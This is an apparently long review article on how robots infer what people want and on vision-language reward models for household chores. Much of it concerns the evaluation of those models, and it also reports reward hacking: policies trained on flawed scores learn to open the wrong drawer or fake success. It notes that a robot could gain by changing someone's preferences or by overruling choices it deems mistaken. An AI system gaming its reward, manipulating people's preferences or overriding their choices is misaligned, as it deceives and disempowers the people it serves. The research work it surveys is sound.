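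Teaching a robot can mean choosing an action that would be slightly worse if the person were working alone. In the paper's example, a person makes two items, and a robot then makes a large batch. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot can infer that they value the two about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50, so giving up 0.02 at the start gains about 4 later.

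This improves on a robot that assumes the person it watches ignores it. It also lets the robot ask the person with the dirty dishes whether they would like a reminder. A single answer could show whether they are resting or procrastinating, which the robot might not learn from years of watching.

A person's answer only helps if the robot can trust it. The original assistance game assumes that the person knows their own reward and chooses well given how the robot will respond. Suppose that at noon they ask for a reminder, and at eight in the evening they tell the robot to be quiet. The game gives the robot no way to tell which instruction is the mistake. A designer might decide that calm requests made in advance count for more than tired ones. That may be a good rule, but it is a normative assumption that the robot didn't learn from the person's behaviour.

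People's accounts of themselves are also unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that question order can change how people describe their values. They also cite a study in which people disagreed about which choices in a gambling problem were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

A robot that learns what people want can also go wrong by influencing them. Advertising can lead someone to buy a product, and a system that learns from purchases may conclude that they wanted it all along. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a robot could gain from changing someone's preference even if it thinks the new preference is probably not genuine. If the new preference is much easier to satisfy, even a small chance that it is genuine may make the change look worthwhile to the robot.

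### Whether behaviour is the right thing to learn from

Economists have long inferred people's preferences from their choices and used the results to judge whether a policy makes people better off. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has some of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The researchers inferred what people wanted from the cars they owned and traded, then simulated a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel. In the simulation, most citizens were better off, tax revenue from cars rose and carbon dioxide emissions fell. The researchers judged who was better off by the preferences they had inferred from people's own choices, so they didn't have to decide which drivers had bought the wrong car.

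There are good reasons to be cautious about treating people's choices as mistakes. People have to give something up when they choose, whereas they can easily say they care about a tidy kitchen. An observer may also mistake a sensible choice for an error, as when someone leaves the dishes in the sink because the noise would wake a baby. And a robot that can declare someone's choices mistaken has a justification for overruling them, which becomes more dangerous as the robot becomes more capable.

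The case against the economists' approach relies on people who disapprove of their own behaviour. Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day but wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking perfectly and still be wrong about what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the approach acceptable in many cases, but point out that failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't show that someone wanted to fail. False beliefs are an even clearer example. Someone who leaves the dishes for a housemate, not knowing the housemate has moved out, doesn't want to find the dishes still there in the morning, and most people would recognise this without any theory of rationality.

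However, there may not be anything more definite behind the behaviour for a robot to find. Christiano suggests that cognitive scientists may eventually conclude that the question of what a person really wants isn't well defined. The most principled answer to what the human brain optimises might be something like reproductive success, which nobody wants a household robot to pursue. People who prefer to learn values instead of observed preferences therefore still have to say whose judgement decides those values: the person's now, the person's after reflection, or someone else's.

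A robot can help with many chores without knowing why a person left them undone. If it can wash up quietly overnight, that suits the person who wanted to rest, the one who kept putting it off and the one who was waiting for the housemate to do it. But the robot can't avoid judging what the smoker wants, because when it does the shopping it has to either buy the cigarettes or leave them on the shelf.

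## Reward models for household robots and what they overlook

A household robot needs a way to tell whether an attempt went well, even if it can already infer what its owner wants. The reward code that language models write usually needs exact object positions from a simulator, which aren't available in a real kitchen. Researchers have therefore begun to train general-purpose reward models, which score a video of a robot against a written instruction. If such a model works on unfamiliar chores, people don't have to record demonstrations or compare attempts for each new one.

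### Scoring a video against an instruction

Most of these reward models start from a vision-language model. They take an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and frames from the robot's cameras. They may output an estimate of progress from 0 to 1, a probability that the task is complete, or a choice between two moments or attempts. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, trained a separate model for each kind of output.

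Scoring every frame by hand would take far too long, so the researchers based the progress labels on elapsed time. They sampled 11 evenly spaced frames from each successful recording and labelled them from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If a robot takes 20 seconds to put a cup in the sink, the frame at 10 seconds gets 0.5, whether the robot is carrying the cup or still fumbling with the handle. Training raised the share of frames where the model's estimate was within 0.2 of the label from 42% to 51%. The gain was modest, but the progress scores still improved robot policies in simulation and on four real tasks.

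### Making failures out of successes

Recordings of successful attempts include no examples that deserve a low final score. This is a serious gap because public robot data consists mostly of demonstrations. The Open X-Embodiment collection, for instance, has about a million from 22 kinds of robot. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) turned these successes into examples of failure in two ways.

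The first method keeps the video and changes the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove shows success if that was the instruction. For "place pepper in the shelf" it shows partial progress, since the robot moved the pepper, and for "clean the pot on the stove" it shows none. One model describes the video, another proposes new instructions, and a final check rejects labels that don't fit.

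The second is to keep the instruction and cut the video short. If the recording stops while the pepper is still in the air, it shows an unfinished attempt.

Each example has a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (every requirement met). The researchers also included real successes and failures from RoboArena, where people at several sites test robot policies and score the results. They trained two reward models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on about 45,000 scored videos.

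Without the artificial failures, the smaller model's average error on the full test rose from 0.85 points to 1.45. But on the RoboArena videos alone, the error hardly changed, probably because the training data already included real failures by the same type of robot.

But changing the instruction or cutting the video doesn't change how the robot moves. The robot with the pepper is competently doing a different job. Neither method can produce a video of a robot knocking the pot off the stove.

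### How accurate the scores are

Lee and colleagues tested 22 vision-language models, including their own two, on 2,831 videos whose scores a person had checked. They measured the *mean absolute error*, which is the average distance between the predicted score and the correct one:

error = average of |predicted score − correct score|

If the correct scores for three videos are 5, 2 and 1, and a model predicts 4, 2 and 3, its predictions are off by 1, 0 and 2, so its average error is 1. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest error, at 0.665, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.691. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically on robot data, came 11th with 0.906, and the worst model had an error of 1.607.

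The errors behind these averages vary a lot. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one group of videos and 1.37 on another. The best model overall was off by 1.39 points on a two-armed robot, which is enough to confuse a nearly finished task with one that has barely started.

A more accurate reward model should produce a better robot, and Lee and colleagues tested this in simulation. They took versions of a reward model from different stages of its training, along with the untrained original, and used each to train policies on three tasks. The correlation between reward accuracy and policy success was 0.83, so accuracy accounted for about 69% of the variation in success (0.83²). However, these were mostly better and worse versions of the same model, so the result doesn't show that two different models with the same average error are equally safe to train on.

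The researchers also trained a real robot arm on two tasks with three sources of reward. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Training with RoboReward clearly improved the robot's performance. Its successes in 20 attempts rose from one to ten on the first task and from two to 16 on the second. The remaining gap between RoboReward and human rewards is less certain. On the first task, human rewards led to 15 successes against RoboReward's ten, a difference that could be partly luck.

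### Comparing whole attempts

Progress labels work better for smooth successes than for failures. If a robot picks up a cup, drops it, picks it up again and then runs out of time, it is hard to say how much progress it had made at each moment. It is much easier to judge that the attempt was worse than a successful one.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, used this to learn from failed recordings that have no scores. Their model learns progress from successful videos, in much the same way as Wu and colleagues' model, and also learns to pick the better of two videos. No person makes these comparisons. A program generates them in three ways:

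- It pairs a demonstration with a failed attempt at the same task, and marks the demonstration as better.
- It pairs videos of two different tasks, and marks the one that matches the instruction as better.
- It plays part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work, and marks the normal version as better.

The model learned from more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, and was tested on how well its scores ordered failed, mediocre and successful attempts in new scenes. A version that learned only progress scored 0.31, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (correct order). Adding comparisons without real failures raised the score to 0.54, and adding real failures raised it to 0.64.

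Liang and colleagues then trained a real robot arm that started with a 20% success rate. With Robometer's rewards, the arm reached 85% in at most 45 minutes, compared with 55% with the smaller RoboReward model. On a two-stage task, it reached 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. They attribute the difference mainly to RoboReward often giving the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object.

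### High scores for bad behaviour

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that today's robot reward models are too generous, and that the main cause is a shortage of recordings of robots behaving badly. They tested three models that represent the main approaches:

- *ReWiND* learns from successful recordings and artificial failures, such as videos played backwards.
- *GVL* asks a general vision-language model, here GPT-5, to reason about the frames and give each one a score, without any robot training.
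- *Robo-Dopamine* is a vision-language model with further training on progress labels.

The test used human judgements of real robots from RoboArena, where an evaluator chooses a task and several policies attempt it from similar starting positions. Without knowing which policy is which, the evaluator scores each attempt from 0 to 100, and for some pairs also says which is better and why. Tian and colleagues took every pair of attempts with different human scores and checked whether the reward model ranked them in the same order. Random guessing would be right half the time.

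| Type of task | Pairs in the same order as the human scores |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 72–77% |
| Turning objects to a new position, pouring | Low to mid 60s |
| Using a tool, such as wiping a whiteboard | 52–62% |

The models did worst on the tasks most like cleaning. Wiping a surface well depends on the robot's technique, which is harder to judge than whether a block has reached a bowl.

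In one of Tian and colleagues' own recordings, a two-armed robot was instructed to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards. In another video, a robot poured nuts from a cup and spilled some beside the plate, but the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. In both cases, the models gave more weight to the robot's apparent progress toward the goal than to the damage or mess on the way.

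These videos are the main evidence that the models score attempts too high. The ranking test shows only that the models rank attempts differently from people, which can also happen when a model scores the better attempt too low.

Next, the researchers gave GVL examples of bad behaviour in its prompt, without retraining it. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on picking, placing and pushing, where failures are easy to see. On pouring and tool use, accuracy improved by about 10%, but only when the prompt also included a score for every moment of a failed attempt, which showed how far the reward should fall and when.

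Nobody had such moment-by-moment scores. People had only chosen which attempt in each pair they preferred, so the researchers had GVL generate ten sets of scores for each pair and kept one that agreed with that choice.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper's main argument. The descriptions of failures given to GVL came from evaluators' comments on the same tasks used in the test, so the experiment shows that a reward model judges a task better when given descriptions of how robots fail at that task. The Robometer results suggest that a large collection of failures might also help with a chore that isn't in it, but this experiment doesn't show that.

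Tian and colleagues also answer some objections. Vision-language models' training data already includes many accidents, but few involve robots and come with a human judgement of how bad they were. Cameras don't record forces or sounds, but the human evaluators noticed the failures without feeling the robot's grip. A reward model could instead output its uncertainty, but without failures to test it on, its designers can't measure how often it wrongly rewards them.

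Robots often fail in laboratories and workplaces, but researchers usually discard the recordings because they aren't useful for training a policy by imitation. Keeping and sharing these recordings would cost much less than breaking things on purpose to record new failures.

### Learning from successes alone

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, tried to detect failures without any examples of them. Their model learns from successful recordings how a scene should change over the next half second. It then compares this prediction with what actually happened. Both changes are lists of numbers that summarise the difference between two images. In slightly simplified form, the reward is:

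reward = direction × size − 0.3 × (1 − size)

*Direction* is 1 if the actual change points the same way as the predicted one and −1 if it points the opposite way. *Size* is the smaller of the two changes divided by the larger, so it is 1 when they match. A robot that moves a cup in the right direction but only half as far as expected earns 0.5 − 0.15, or 0.35. A robot that stalls earns about −0.3, and one that moves the cup the right distance in the opposite direction earns −1. A progress model might give all three attempts a high score if the cup is already near the sink.

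Zhang and colleagues tested the model on 400 recordings of real robots. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 95% of the time, compared with 93% for Robometer and 41% for Robo-Dopamine. However, 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations and all the failures came from a robot's own policy, so a model could do well by recognising the smoother movements of a human operator.

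They also used the rewards to improve a real robot's policy on four tasks, including putting a cucumber on a plate and opening a bag. In 200 trials, the robot succeeded 34.5% of the time with these rewards, against 28% with Robometer's rewards and 17% with imitation alone. The improvement over imitation is convincing, but the improvement over Robometer is small enough that it could be due to chance.

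Recordings of successful attempts contain more information about failure than progress labels capture. They are most useful for detecting visible departures from the normal movement, such as a drop, a stall or a missed grasp. But an unusual movement isn't always bad, and someone may not mind if the robot wipes the table from left to right instead of right to left. The model also has no evidence about how much worse it is to drop a glass than a sponge, so people have to provide that information.

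### Progress models trained on real mistakes

Other researchers have started to collect the missing data. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, released 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles, with labels on the exact frames in which it made a mistake, such as closing its gripper on nothing. The target score falls during a mistake and rises again as the robot recovers. They point out that a reversed video is a poor substitute, since it can show physically impossible movements. A cup that slips out of a gripper, for example, doesn't retrace its path to the table. However, every recording ends in success, so the collection includes only mistakes that the robot or its operator could correct.

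*Yuheng* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on successful, mediocre and failed attempts, and measures progress with a written rubric instead of elapsed time. For each task, an AI model first writes out the stages and what counts as completing them, then scores each frame by how much of the task is done. A robot that pauses keeps the same score until it moves on, and one that drops the object loses most of its score. When the trained model judges a new task, it also receives key frames from one successful demonstration, with a progress value for each.

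They tested it on 1,101 recordings of 90 new tasks, of which 60% were unsuccessful. "Frame error" in the table is the average error in percentage points. "Final result" is how often a model correctly placed the end of the attempt in the bottom, middle or top third of the scale.

| Model | Saw a demonstration of the task | Frame error | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuheng, 27 billion parameters | Yes | 9.8 | 78.7% |
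| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 12.0 | 80.9% |
| Yuheng, 4 billion parameters | Yes | 11.3 | 74.1% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | No | 18.5 | 57.3% |
| Robometer, 4 billion parameters | No | 22.9 | 54.6% |

The newest models are far better at recognising failure than those from early 2026. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, judged the final result slightly better than Yuheng did. But the demonstration gave the top three models an advantage. The test also measured agreement with the same kind of AI-written rubric that Yuheng had trained on, although people checked and corrected the labels.

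Even a perfect progress score would measure only how much of the task is complete. A robot that loads every plate but chips one loses points only if the rubric mentions chipped plates. In Liu and colleagues' approach, the task still has to be specified, but the specification is in the rubric, which is in plain language and which a person can correct.

### What happens when a robot trains on a flawed score

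Occasional wrong scores do little harm if a reward model only sorts videos, but they matter more when a policy trains on them, because training favours any behaviour that scores well. In OpenAI's early experiments, this led to a gripper that only appeared to hold an object. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) gives a recent example from a simulated nut-assembly task. A vision-language model often reported success too early, and the predicted reward rose during training even though the robot never completed the task.

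A robot that never succeeds is at least easy to notice. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a kind of reward hacking that is easier to miss because the robot also gets better at its task. They told a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The starting policy opened the right drawer in 17% of attempts, and in 14% it failed and pulled the upper drawer further out. They then trained it with different rewards:

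| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward, larger model | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| The simulator's own record of the middle drawer | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

An engineer who checked only the success rate would think the training had worked. Robometer's overall accuracy on the starting policy's attempts is also misleading. It scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but most failures are easy to recognise because the robot achieves almost nothing. When the failure is opening the wrong drawer, the figure drops to 54%, barely better than guessing. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to ask for the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one.

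Their explanation uses a formula much like the Boltzmann one. When training rewards high scores but penalises moving too far from the starting policy, the best policy is:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. On average, Robometer gave successes 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32, which puts the other failures at about 0.18. If every attempt gets the average score for its type and β is 0.5, successes rise from 17% to 30%, wrong-drawer failures rise from 14% to 23%, and other failures fall from 69% to 47%. Wrong-drawer failures can become more common even if they score lower than successes, as long as they score higher than the useless attempts they replace.

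Engineers can test a reward model before training by recording the starting policy's attempts, having someone label the failures, and checking whether any serious type of failure scores above the attempts it would replace. The test gave the right answer in all nine of the researchers' studies, and in seven the researchers made the prediction before training. In one study, the robot had to stack a red cube but often picked up a similar one. Robometer happened to give higher scores to cubes taken from one of the two positions. When the wrong cube was in that position, training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%.

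The drawer problem also appeared on a real robot arm. Over 120 trials, policies trained on Robometer in simulation opened the wrong drawer and failed 24% of the time, compared with 8% for the starting policy and 10% for policies trained on the simulator's own record.

Luo and colleagues fixed the fault by changing the images. After each simulated attempt, their software returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, then renders new images for Robometer to score. Opening the wrong drawer then earns little reward, because the new images show the upper drawer in its starting position. On the starting policy's attempts, wrong-drawer failures now averaged 0.19, below the average of 0.27 for all attempts. On the real arm, wrong-drawer failures fell to 11%, and the success rate did not drop.

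This fix works well for drawers but could cause problems in cleaning. If the robot knocks over a vase on its way to the right drawer, the software stands the vase up again before scoring, so the reward doesn't reflect the damage. An instruction such as "tidy the room" also doesn't name the objects the robot should move.

*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun et al., 2026) adds its learned reward as a change in potential, so a bad progress estimate doesn't change which policy is best. The method still needs a separate, correct signal that the task is done.

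### A value function for folding laundry

The company Physical Intelligence kept people involved in judging the results. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe how it improved a *vision-language-action model*, a network that takes in images and an instruction and outputs a robot's movements. The model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The company then repeated three steps for each skill:

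1. The robot attempts the task. A person labels each attempt as a success or failure, and may take over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network, the *value function*, learns from all the recordings so far to predict how many more steps the robot needs to finish.
3. The policy trains on all the recordings again, with an extra input that marks whether each action made things better or worse than expected.

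The third step uses each action's *advantage*:

advantage = reward over the next few steps + value afterwards − value before

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the robot needs 100 more steps to fold a shirt, so the value is −100. Ten steps later, it needs only 80 more. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100, or +10, so those actions were better than expected. If it instead drops the shirt and now needs 120 more steps, the advantage is −30. The policy learns from both cases, so it can use bad attempts that ordinary imitation would have to discard. When the robot is working, the extra input is set to "better".

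Amin and colleagues show that robots can learn useful household skills from their own mistakes when people label the outcomes. On some of the hardest tasks, their method more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

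Because people provide the labels and the value function keeps learning from new attempts, a policy has less chance to exploit a fixed error than one trained on a frozen reward model. But someone has to label every attempt, and general-purpose reward models are meant to remove that work. A single label for the whole attempt also carries little detail. If the robot folds the shirt neatly but pushes a mug off the table, the person has to decide whether the whole attempt was a success.

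### Robots that clean homes in 2026

Autonomous robots still mostly cannot clean a whole home. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a 2026 review of what robots can do, found that companies already use self-navigating robots to deliver food and move goods, but that robots for most household tasks are not yet in commercial use. In October 2025, Fortune reported that Neo, a humanoid home robot made by 1X, did none of the tasks autonomously in a test by a Wall Street Journal reporter. For complicated chores such as cleaning a bathroom, an employee in a virtual-reality headset would take control.

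Tau Robotics began selling robot cleaning in San Francisco in summer 2026. Its pilot programme is open to 1,000 households and costs $30 an hour, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. The humanoid robots, which cost $50,000 each to make, vacuum, clean kitchen counters and take out the rubbish. According to Humanoid.guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid cleaning service in San Francisco*, the chief executive, Alex Koch, said that current AI can't fully control a humanoid robot on its own, so a person operates it remotely from a central location with help from AI.

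When a person controls the robot, it doesn't need a reward function to leave a vase alone, because the operator already knows to do that or can ask. CBS News reports that the robots will at first learn by imitating people. Recordings of successful cleaning are the most useful for imitation, but a reward model would also need recordings in which the operator spills something or breaks a glass, along with the customer's opinion of the result.
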